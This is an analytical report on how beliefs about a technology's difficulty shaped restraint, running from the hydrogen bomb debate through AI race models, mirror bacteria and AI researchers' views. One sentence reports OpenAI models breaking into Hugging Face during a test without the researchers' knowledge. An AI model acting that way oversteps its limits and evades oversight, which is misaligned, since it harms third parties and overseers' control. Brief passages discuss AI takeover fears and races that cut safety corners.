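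York also examined the claim that the United States could safely hold back. It tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviets tested a comparable bomb in November 1955. York imagined that the Americans had not started work on the bomb in 1950 but the Soviets had. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested theirs in November 1955. The Americans, alarmed by a smaller Soviet test in August 1953, would have tested theirs between September 1955 and April 1956. In the meantime they would have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, which they tested in November 1952.

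York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have taken until 1957 or 1958. The American test had shown them that a better design existed, and its fallout may have contained clues to how it worked. His reasoning about production is persuasive, because a few months' difference in a first test matters little when it takes years to build a useful number of weapons. The later Soviet date is more of a guess, because York had little more than Soviet tests and public statements from which to infer what Soviet scientists could have done without help.

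### A presidential order and a worse estimate

Truman ordered work on the Super to continue on 31 January 1950, and the technical outlook then got worse. Bethe, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, recalled that there was no clear technical programme at the time of the order, and that new calculations soon showed the optimism of autumn 1949 to have been very shaky. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, working partly with Fermi, found that the reaction would probably die out. Estimates of the tritium required rose so much that, in November, the commission's new chairman told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary ones.

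Ulam heard that the results once drove Teller to tears. He recalled that Oppenheimer "seemed rather glad to learn of the difficulties". That winter, a panel chaired by Oppenheimer concluded that a hydrogen bomb was unlikely within five years and that Los Alamos should concentrate on atomic bombs. Strauss complained that people who had earlier opposed the hydrogen bomb for moral reasons were now relying on scientific ones.

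Strauss was right that the arguments had changed. Truman had overruled the moral case, so technical doubt was the easiest objection left to raise. But Oppenheimer's side had not invented the technical doubts. Ulam, who said he had never had moral qualms about working on the Super, produced some of the calculations most damaging to the design. Teller himself offered the committee determination but no new ideas that autumn.

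### The change of 1951

Early in 1951 Ulam took an idea to Teller, who combined it with his own work and had a new design on paper by 4 April. The design removed many of the old obstacles and made the bomb look practical and comparatively cheap. In June Oppenheimer hosted a conference on it in Princeton, where by Teller's account he "warmly supported this new approach". The General Advisory Committee soon judged that the design could lead to a test within a year.

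Galison and Bernstein call the new design the real turning point for most of the scientists. Several who had opposed the Super in 1949, including Rabi, Fermi and Hans Bethe, then worked on it at least part of the time. Galison and Bernstein add that open opposition had also come to look futile. Fermi, however, had been working on the bomb since 1950, while his own results were making it look less likely to work, so the new design cannot explain why he began.

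### Oppenheimer's two explanations

In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was central to it. He testified that the 1949 report had expressed uncertainty about whether the bomb was feasible but had not called it unfeasible, and that no member of the committee had objected to this assessment. By his account, the committee did not base its advice against the bomb on a belief that it would fail.

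Oppenheimer's best-known explanation, which AI researchers have since quoted, was that scientists who come across something "technically sweet" go ahead with it, and leave the argument about its use until they have made it work. He said that was how it had been with the atomic bomb, and that he could hardly imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if the committee had known then what it learned by early 1951.

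Both statements can be true if they concern different parts of the difficulty estimate. In 1949 the committee thought a bomb of some kind would probably work, but that it might be expensive, too big to deliver and no better value than atomic bombs. The 1951 design resolved much of this doubt. With that design, the committee would have had to drop its doubts about cost, and its report would have read differently even if it had still advised against the bomb. Oppenheimer's claim about the tone is weaker than a claim that the advice would have changed.

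The moral argument is harder to reconcile with the second statement. If the Super was wrong because its use would mean slaughtering civilians, a cheaper and more reliable Super was worse. The committee could have softened its tone only if it had been weighing the moral objection against the bomb's technical promise. In that remark, Oppenheimer attributed the change to the design's appeal. A better design might also have mattered for a more respectable reason, that an American example of restraint would achieve less if the Soviets could easily build the bomb too, but he did not mention the Soviets.

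Oppenheimer's conduct also fits the remark badly. In September 1945 he advised against the Super while describing its prospects as favourable. In 1952, a year after the "technically sweet" design appeared, he served on a State Department panel that tried to prevent the first full-scale test. The panel argued that nobody could develop the bomb without testing it, so there might still be time for an agreement with the Soviets to ban it. Only his warm reception of the new design in June 1951 closely matches what he said.

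Oppenheimer was also defending himself against accusers who said he had obstructed the bomb, so it helped him to show that the committee had assessed it fairly and that he had changed his mind once it looked workable. The letters and reports of 1945 and 1949 are better evidence of his reasons at the time. In them, he opposed a bomb he thought would probably work.

### Why Bethe refused and then joined

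Bethe had helped with the wartime work on the Super and took out a patent on the device in 1949. That October he was seriously considering a full-time return to Los Alamos, and Teller believed he could count on him. Bethe decided against it after talking to Victor Weisskopf about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. He testified in 1954 that they had to agree that even if their side won such a war, the world afterwards would not be one they wanted to preserve.

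In February 1950, after Truman's order, Hans Bethe wrote to Bradbury that developing the bomb was morally wrong and unwise for national security, and that he would avoid all discussion of it but might reconsider if war broke out. He said publicly that the only good reason to build the bomb was that the Soviets might get it first and force the United States to surrender. He had therefore named two conditions for changing his mind before either arose.

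After the Korean War began in June 1950, Bethe reluctantly agreed to act as a consultant on the hydrogen bomb. He still hoped that it would prove scientifically impossible, which would have spared both countries, so he could work on it while wanting it to fail. If the bomb were impossible, nobody would have to trust the Soviets to keep a promise not to build one.

The new design ended that hope. Bethe now thought the bomb could certainly be built and that the Soviets could build one too, so he joined the effort. His moral judgement of the weapon need not have changed, because he had always treated a Soviet bomb as an exception to his opposition. Among the scientists in the dispute, he is the clearest example of someone who abandoned restraint because he revised his estimate of the difficulty.

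In a May 1952 memorandum, Bethe wrote that the new design came from "a series of accidents" and that none of the steps was obvious. He thought the 1950 calculations would have led nearly every scientist to give up. If he was right, the American discovery was weak evidence that the Soviets would soon make the same one. Teller, who thought the work had gone too slowly, described the idea as a natural result of earlier research, which would have made a Soviet discovery more likely.

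Each man's account suited his side of a quarrel about whether Los Alamos had wasted time. Bethe explains in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb* that he wrote his longer history in 1954 to answer a book that had badly distorted the story. But he could have believed that the idea came by luck and still been afraid to assume the Soviets would not find it. Frisch and Peierls had worried about Germany in much the same way, with even less information.

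### The order, the war, rivalry and curiosity

Until Truman's order in January 1950, scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb could try to persuade the government not to build it, but afterwards they could only decline to help. Fermi, who had called the weapon evil three months earlier, began working on it after the order, possibly because of it. Bethe kept refusing. Bradbury reported in March 1950 that Richard Feynman, a theorist who had worked at Los Alamos, was "pretty definitely 'no'", and that Julian Schwinger at Harvard would not come as things stood.

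The Korean War explains Bethe's decision to help with the hydrogen bomb in the second half of 1950 better than estimates of its difficulty do. He had said in advance that a war might change his mind, and it did so while the bomb was looking less feasible.

Rivalry with the Soviets influenced the whole dispute, but it pushed people in different directions. The Soviet atomic bomb led Lawrence to campaign for the hydrogen bomb, while it convinced Oppenheimer and Conant that the two countries had to stop before building something worse. Rivalry also affected recruitment. John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist on leave in Europe, did not want to join the project. Then, over breakfast in Copenhagen, Niels Bohr asked him whether he thought Europe would be free of Soviet control without the atomic bomb. Wheeler went to Los Alamos in the spring of 1950, before the Korean War and a year before anyone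 had a workable design.

By the spring of 1951 the order was more than a year old, the war was continuing and the Soviet threat was nothing new. The main change was the design, so it probably explains why Bethe committed himself and why Oppenheimer stopped calling the bomb a distant prospect. But these are only a few people. According to a participant's memoir in the National Security Archive's *Hydrogen Bomb Physicist's Book Runs Afoul of Energy Department*, Teller, Wheeler and Lothar Nordheim were about the only senior scientists to join full-time from outside. Fermi, Bethe and the mathematician John von Neumann were consultants.

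Curiosity is the hardest of these causes to isolate. Bradbury told his staff in 1945 that another test "might even be FUN", and Galison and Bernstein think the 1951 design attracted some physicists for purely technical reasons. But curiosity could also keep people away from weapons. Early in 1950 Teller complained that physicists had been on "a honeymoon with mesons", the subatomic particles many were then studying, and told them to go back to the weapons laboratories. Some of those who stayed at their universities objected to the bomb, and others may have just preferred their own research.

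## Why the same estimate can favour caution or speed

In the autumn of 1949, Oppenheimer's committee and Lewis Strauss agreed about the hydrogen bomb's chances of working but disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would hold back. The effect of a team's restraint depends on how likely its rivals are to succeed without that team's work, and a general estimate of difficulty is not enough to determine this.

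### Two teams and one technology

A simple calculation, original to this report, illustrates the problem. Suppose a team would succeed in building a dangerous technology with probability p, and a single rival would independently succeed with probability q. If both try, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If the team holds back, the probability is q. Holding back therefore lowers the probability by p(1 − q), the chance that the team would have succeeded and its rival failed.

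Holding back may also have a downside, because it makes the rival more likely to be the only one with the technology. That probability rises from q(1 − p) if both try to q if the team holds back, an increase of pq.

| Team's chance, p | Rival's chance, q | Fall in the chance that anyone has it, p(1 − q) | Rise in the chance that the rival alone has it, pq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
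| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

If two teams each have a 0.1 chance of building a weapon, one team achieves little by holding back, because it would probably have failed anyway. It achieves just as little if each team's chance is 0.9, because its rival would probably have succeeded anyway. A scientist who learns only that a weapon is easier to build than everyone thought therefore cannot tell whether restraint has become more or less useful.

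A lead makes much more difference. A team with a 0.9 chance of success achieves nine times as much by holding back if its rival's chance is 0.1 as it does if the rival's chance is also 0.9. If the team mainly fears a rival's monopoly, its own chance, p, does not affect the comparison. With q as the rival's chance, the ratio of benefit to cost is p(1 − q)/(pq), which equals (1 − q)/q. The benefit is nine times the cost when q is 0.1, and a ninth of it when q is 0.9. Frisch and Peierls were in effect worried about a high q, because their low estimate of the critical mass raised Germany's chances as well as Britain's.

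A rival's chances can also change very quickly. According to Ord, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction before the news of fission made the idea easy to reach. Someone could have kept the idea quiet in 1938, but not by February 1939.

The calculation assumes that the two teams' chances are independent, which is often badly wrong. Suppose each team has a 0.5 chance of success only because nobody knows whether the technology is possible, and either team would certainly build it if it is. The formula gives 0.25, but holding back achieves nothing, because the rival succeeds whenever the team would have. Doubt about whether a technology is possible is therefore a poor reason to think that one's own restraint will matter, and doubt about the rival's competence is a better one.

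One team's restraint also has less benefit when there are more rivals. If each team independently has a 0.5 chance of reaching the capability, one team's restraint lowers the chance that any team reaches it by 0.25 when there is one rival, but by less than 0.02 when there are five.

The calculation also leaves out time. A team that holds back may delay a technology by years even if a rival is certain to build it eventually, and in 1945 Arthur Compton thought ten years might be enough for an international government to form. Apart from the danger of a monopoly, the calculation treats the technology as equally harmful whoever builds it, although some builders would be more careful than others or less inclined to use it.

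### How failure and success change the estimate

Researchers revise their estimates as they watch one another, and they learn from failure much more slowly than from success. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 0.5 chance that something is feasible. If it is feasible, each laboratory working on it succeeds at a rate of 0.2 per year. Two laboratories work for five years, which makes ten laboratory-years, and neither succeeds. The chance of such a run of failure is e⁻², or about 0.14, if the thing is feasible, and 1 if it is not. By Bayes's rule, the probability that it is feasible is now

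0.14 / (0.14 + 1) ≈ 0.12

The probability would have been about 0.40 after one year and 0.23 after three. If one laboratory then succeeds and the other hears of it, the probability immediately rises to 1.

Researchers in a field can therefore gradually come to believe, over years, that they have nothing to worry about, and then lose that belief in a day. By then, people who might have prepared precautions may have stopped thinking about them, and their rivals learn the news at the same time.

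Economists have studied this in races between companies. Earlier models usually assumed that everyone knew the prize was attainable, and in some of them a company gave up as soon as a rival got slightly ahead. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) instead assumes that companies do not know how hard the problem is. A rival's success at an intermediate stage leaves a company further behind and less likely to win, but it also suggests that the project is not so hard after all, or as Choi puts it, "If you can do that, why not me?" The company that has fallen behind may therefore speed up. Choi suggests that the model may also explain why companies shelve innovations, presumably because revealing a success encourages competitors. Szilard and Gregory Breit kept good results out of the *Physical Review* for the same reason.

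*Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models companies that become more pessimistic the longer they go without success. As they do, they spend less and may leave the race. Extra competitors make every company work harder at a given level of optimism, but they also change how fast optimism falls, because more companies are failing at once. The model therefore gives no simple answer to whether more competitors mean more research.

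Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* solves a similar race exactly. A company's effort equals the effort it would make if it knew the project was feasible, multiplied by the probability it currently assigns to feasibility. More rivals raise effort in the short run and lower it in the long run. If joining the race costs something, the number of companies that join depends on how optimistic they are at the start.

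Hussain's example is cold fusion. In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, two chemists at the University of Utah, announced that they had produced fusion at room temperature. They had not checked the experiment, because they feared another team would announce it first. Laboratories rushed to repeat the work, most failed, and research fell to a low but steady level. The race led to a premature claim that the problem was easy, and the claim then drew many more laboratories into the race for a while.

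The companies in these models seek profit and do not consider whether they might harm anyone. A company that cuts its spending because it no longer expects to succeed is like the German physicists after 1942. It may look restrained, but it would resume spending at the first sign that it could succeed.

The arithmetic also often overstates how much can be learned from failure, because laboratories tend to fail for the same reasons. During the war, American, British and Soviet teams all tried to separate uranium isotopes with centrifuges and gave up. Small teams succeeded after the war with fairly minor innovations, and centrifuges turned out to be about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Ord thinks the American and Soviet teams had committed too quickly to one basic design. When several teams make the same mistake, their failures provide little more evidence than a single team's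 failure would. Secrecy weakens the inference further, because a rival that hides its success looks the same as one that has failed.

Newer work models learning in more detail but has not settled how it affects restraint. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) models a company that watches a noisy signal whose speed and clarity it cannot improve, and examines how competition affects the company's decisions to keep experimenting or deploy the result. In *Technology Speed Limits*, which allows for danger, going slowly also has a drawback because people learn less from development.

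### Why knowing more can make a race worse

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI, in which teams can go faster by skimping on safety. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

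A team that succeeds in building AI gets 1, and the other teams get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters more than taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own level of safety.

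They compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Setting μ to 2 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

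Ignorance is always safest in this model. A team that doesn't know where it stands might win without cutting its precautions, so cutting them could needlessly put its own success at risk. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting them. When all teams know everything, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.25 gives a 75% chance.

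In a footnote to their model, Armstrong and colleagues remark that AI researchers know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build or which routes lead to it, so in effect they do not know their own capability. On this reading, a better estimate of the difficulty makes the race more dangerous because each team learns more about its own capability.

This result should not carry much weight on its own. In the model, someone always builds the AI, so teams cannot decline or stop and can only build it more carefully. The teams also draw their capabilities from the same known range, so a team that knows nothing about its rival expects an average one. Not knowing a rival's progress is calming only if a team assumes the rival is ordinary. Frisch and Peierls did not know how far the Germans had got, and they planned for the worst.

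The finding about close competitors is more convincing because it does not depend on what the teams assume about strangers. A leading team can take precautions without losing its lead only if its competitors are far enough behind.

### Short races and long ones

A difficulty estimate is often a date, and *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models how the length of a race affects safety. Two developers compete over W rounds. In each round they share a small benefit, b, according to speed, and whoever finishes first gets a large prize, B. Safe development costs extra and moves at speed 1. Unsafe development moves at a higher speed, s, but risks losing everything, with a probability that rises to p_r for a developer that is always unsafe. Monitors may also catch an unsafe developer, who then earns nothing for that round.

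Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some begin safely and then copy the other developer's last choice. Developers tend to imitate whoever is doing better, and the model calculates which behaviour becomes common.

The length of the race matters because the prize is spread over its rounds. With a prize of 10,000 and a benefit of 4 per round, the prize is worth 100 per round in a race of 100 rounds, so speed matters far more to developers than the benefit from each round. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the benefit matters more. In the simulations, unsafe development dominated short races unless the risk was very high, and safe strategies usually dominated long ones.

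In a short race, the outcome depends on two thresholds for p_r. If all developers are unsafe, they finish s times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p_r. They would all do better by being safe when s(1 − p_r) < 1, or p_r > 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, which keeps unsafe behaviour attractive until p_r reaches 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, developers race unsafely although they would all gain from being careful. More competitors widen this range.

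The model supports the idea that people who think a prize is near will cut corners for it. Han and colleagues also use it to argue that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking when a technology is far off, because safe development can then be needlessly slow. This follows only because they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. Their extension of the model spreads the harm from a disaster only among participants in the race, so applying the advice to a technology that could kill people outside the race would be a mistake.

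Everyone in the model knows how long the race will be. Han and colleagues point out that talk about how close AGI is might strongly influence the race, but they leave this for later work.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of the race. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it added to the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

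The experiment did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions. People facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and participants' appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the opponent's behaviour was the most reliable predictor. People tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so.

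The finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less secure. Players who were ahead appeared to take fewer risks if both had played safely in the previous round, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The players also knew throughout how the race worked and could not refuse to take part. Still, the experiment suggests that people in a race pay more attention to their competitor than to the size of the danger. It did not directly test the effect of difficulty, which was the same for everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han also point to recent models by Polborn and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues of how uncertainty and information can encourage risky deployment or too little spending on safety in international races.

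### When the most optimistic team decides

Researchers can go too far even if nobody is racing and everyone wants what is best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step alone, such as publishing a dangerous result. Each member estimates the value of the step with random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, one member who mistakenly estimates its value as positive is enough to cause the harm.

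If each member has a probability p of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile, the chance that at least one of N members takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose the step's true value is −1 and members' errors in estimating it have a standard deviation of 1. The chance that someone goes ahead is then about 16% with one member, 50% with four and 82% with ten. The outcome depends on the most favourable judgement in the group, even if the average judgement is quite accurate.

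Mistakes about difficulty can easily lead to such an error. A team may publish because it thinks a weapon is decades away, or because it thinks everyone else is about to find the same thing. In 1939, Joliot's group made something like both judgements. It published, which ended the attempted pact for everyone, although the group also had its own interests in publishing.

A single refusal can also make a secrecy pact fail, because the pact needs everyone to take part. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and treat it as the same problem in reverse. The member most pessimistic about the pact then decides the outcome.

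Their remedy is for each person to ask what it would mean to be the only one willing to act. If several capable people have had the same opportunity and none has taken it, their inaction is evidence that the step is a bad idea. In one version of the model, harmful and beneficial steps are equally common and estimation errors are as large as the typical stakes. Two people should then each act only if they estimate the step's value at 0.54 or more, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. Other remedies include sharing evidence and deferring to the group, but sharing may be impossible if the evidence itself is dangerous.

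Bostrom and colleagues give Joseph Rotblat as a possible example. In 1939 he realised that a chain reaction might be possible and resolved to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out. They say this triggered the British bomb project, though historians generally attribute the project to Frisch and Peierls's memorandum. Still, Rotblat acted on his own estimate of what the Germans were doing, which is what Bostrom and colleagues warn about. In a later case, in the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, the staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the design together and published it because they thought secrecy was feeding the Cold War.

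*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people acting alone have often done good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. This is a fair criticism of a general rule against acting alone. But the mathematics applies only to steps that are actually harmful, and a good record for unilateral action in general is little evidence about whether people should publish weapon designs.

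The assumption that errors are independent is a bigger weakness. Scientists in one field read the same papers and often share a mistake. In early 1939 almost everyone who thought about a bomb imagined using ordinary uranium, so for a time having more people consider the problem added little variety of opinion. When errors are shared, the curse is weaker than the formula implies, but other people's inaction is also weaker evidence.

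### Does a pause only let others catch up?

If a technology gets easier to build every year, a leader that pauses may find that several others have caught up by the time it resumes. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* argues that in AI, the cost of any particular advance falls exponentially with time, so that the advance goes from impossible to inevitable. Pausing would then not change whether someone eventually builds the technology, and might create an "overhang", in which several companies or countries can reach the same capability at about the same time.

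The argument is right that a pause can do harm by narrowing the leader's margin. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a smaller margin takes fewer precautions. In the two-team calculation, a pause that lets a rival's chance rise from 0.1 to 0.9 removes most of the benefit the leader could have achieved by restraint.

However, *Reflections* says it is hard to predict whether several powers having the technology would be good or bad. If the main fear is that one of them will have a monopoly, as it was in 1940, it could be safer for them all to get it at the same time. A delay also helps if people use it to make the technology safer or to reach an agreement. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, so a pause that halves the lead does not reduce safety if the accompanying agreement also halves the enmity.

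The argument also assumes that rivals progress independently of the leader, when they often learn a great deal from its success. York thought the Soviet Union would probably have taken years longer to build a comparable hydrogen bomb if the United States had not tested one first. A leader that pauses stops providing proof that the next step is possible. How much of its lead it loses therefore depends on whether its rivals are working independently or learning from it, so an AI company considering a pause needs to know which they are doing.

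### Mirror bacteria and the price of stopping early

If rivals become more capable every year, researchers should lose the least by holding back while nobody can yet build the dangerous technology. Biologists recently gave this idea a rough test with mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be an artificial organism built entirely from the opposite forms.

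In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to control mirror bacteria, which could then spread and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The 38 authors thought that making one was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments. They saw that time as a chance to prevent the danger before it existed. They recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria be banned and that funders refuse to pay for it.

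Creating mirror bacteria had been a long-term goal for some of the group. In 2025, two of the group wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research with that goal had halted, and that they knew of no scientist who still had it. They named no one who had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Organisers planned further meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and the US National Academies took up an independent study.

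This is evidence that scientists don't always ignore distant dangers. The British physicists whom Szilard approached in the 1930s did ignore one, but he had only a suspicion and no working reaction. The biologists had a 300-page technical report by specialists in many fields, and most of them had begun as sceptics. People may need much better evidence to act on a distant danger than on a near one.

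The mirror bacteria case does not show that a high estimate of the difficulty produced the restraint. The scientists who issued the warning changed their minds about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be, but still thought that making one was hard. Many other things also made it easy to stop. Only a few scientists were pursuing the goal, nobody was selling a product, and there was no wartime pressure. The benefits were small, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules by other means, and the warning explicitly exempted that research. Fermi and Joliot had much more to give up in 1939.

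The evidence that everyone stopped comes from people who campaigned for researchers to stop, and they would not have heard about a secret programme. Researchers also have not yet faced a real temptation to resume. If mirror bacteria become practical in 2040, the scientists working then will have to decide again, perhaps when they can see a commercial use or have heard a rumour about another country.

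Because mirror bacteria were still a long way off, the biologists could discuss the danger in public, which Frisch and Peierls had not dared to do. Malicious people could also learn from the warning that such a weapon was conceivable, but in 2024 nobody could act on it.

A further proposal is meant to keep the estimated difficulty from falling. Scientists would not make certain components from which someone could assemble a mirror bacterium, including a complete mirror genome, so anyone who tried would face several difficult and expensive steps. In the two-team calculation, this keeps q, the chance that someone else succeeds, low. According to Think Global Health, probably nothing else would work for long, because once the technology is feasible, it is hard to imagine how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated person from using it.

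## What AI researchers believe about difficulty and how they have acted

The biologists gave up on mirror bacteria while they still thought the goal was at least a decade away, but the founders of AI research, who thought human-level machines were two or three decades away, carried on as fast as their funding allowed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who co-wrote some of the first AI programs, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Their example suggests that expecting a powerful technology soon is not enough to make scientists cautious.

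Early AI researchers mostly did not think human-level AI was dangerous. Simon was interested in jobs and management, and he expected the economy to adjust to automation. Minsky's view is less certain. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back, and that with luck the machines would keep us as pets. The article also reported that he expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. He later said that the magazine had misquoted him. If he did make the remark about pets, that concern did not slow his research.

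Alan Turing took the danger more seriously but thought it further off. In a BBC talk in 1951 he called the prospect of machines surpassing people "remote but not astronomically remote", and said that if it happened at all, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years. In another lecture that year he said we should expect machines to take control at some stage, but he did not suggest that anyone stop work on them.

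I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He thought somebody would more likely than not build one in the twentieth century, and he saw that people would have to keep it under control. Yet he opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", but that international competition would make it impossible to stop.

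In 1965 Good wanted to build an ultraintelligent machine quickly because he thought it would save us, and by 1998 he thought restraint was hopeless because of rivals. His estimate of the difficulty had little to do with either position. It would also have been strange to ask for restraint in the 1960s, when computers filled rooms and could play draughts only moderately well. Simon and Minsky would have had to give up their whole field to prevent a harm that nobody could describe in any detail.

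### Sceptics with different advice

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. This is unusually direct evidence of how beliefs about difficulty affect behavior, because he gave the distance of the danger as his reason for not working on it. Long timelines were common at the time. In 2016 the typical researcher in AI Impacts' first survey put human-level machines about 45 years away.

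People still make the same inference when a forecast slips. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, disappointed many users. Lovely's *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian version of an article for MIT Technology Review, reports that David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI, then said the predictions of doom had been wrong. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had now effectively refuted. Neither man was a researcher, and both already wanted lighter regulation, so they may have been using the disappointment mainly to support that position.

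Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He thinks that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, will not lead to human-level intelligence. In 2024 he compared urgent calls to control superhuman AI to urgent calls in 1925 to control jet airliners. As chief AI scientist at Meta he argued for releasing models openly, and he left at the end of 2025 to start a company that would pursue a different approach.

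But LeCun's timeline is not especially long. In October 2024 he said that getting the approach he favours to work would take years, if not a decade. That is sooner than the combined forecast of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed two months later. He is relaxed mainly because he expects engineers to be able to design AI that stays under control, much as they learned to make jet engines reliable. Field cites him as putting the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe below 1%. Persuading him that AGI was five years closer would probably do little to change his conduct.

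In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by contrast, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from their adoption by organisations. They expect adoption to take decades even if invention is fast, which would give societies time to adapt. They recommend strengthening institutions and defences so that they can absorb harm from any source, an approach they call resilience. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few approved developers because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

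Their argument is strong for harms that come from using AI, such as a hospital relying on a bad diagnostic system, but weaker for harms that don't require the victim to adopt the technology. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. The break-in did not depend on how quickly Hugging Face had adopted OpenAI's models.

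Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that language models are unreliable and that current methods are inadequate for AGI. He has also been one of the more insistent supporters of regulation. In spring 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause, and that May he told a US Senate committee that the country needed an agency to oversee AI. His complaint is that companies are releasing systems that don't work properly, and doubts about how powerful a technology will become reassure only people who think its power is what makes it dangerous.

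### The Szilard story in the AI debate

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI. They do not claim to know when such AI will be built. They think the outcome of the research is much easier to predict than its timing, so they see uncertainty about the timing as a reason to stop now.

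Yudkowsky once drew the opposite conclusion from the belief that superhuman AI was achievable. He co-founded the institute in 2000, under another name, to speed up the creation of such AI. Within a few years he had decided that it would be lethal by default and changed the institute's purpose, although he thought building it was no less feasible than before.

In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares retell the conversation in which Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and put it at ten per cent. They conclude that ten per cent isn't remote, not that every remote danger deserves attention. They also conclude that even a great expert's first intuition is a poor guide to drastic change, and they ask what physical argument Fermi could have had for saying "Nuts!".

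Their version simplifies the history by merging Szilard's idea of 1933 with the conversation about fission in early 1939, so that Fermi seems to recommend telling a newly appointed Hitler. They write that Fermi reconsidered, and praise him for letting an argument change his behaviour before the technology existed. But by Szilard's account, Fermi went along with secrecy in 1939 and 1940 only because his colleagues pressured him, which explains his restraint better than a change of mind does.

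The lesson about expert intuitions is sound, but it also applies to optimists about a technology. Simon and Minsky were experts, and their intuitions about drastic change were wrong by decades. The British physicists who doubted Szilard's reactions of 1935 were right. The argument therefore depends heavily on the choice of anecdote, because in the story of Szilard and Fermi, the person who feared the technology was also right that it would work.

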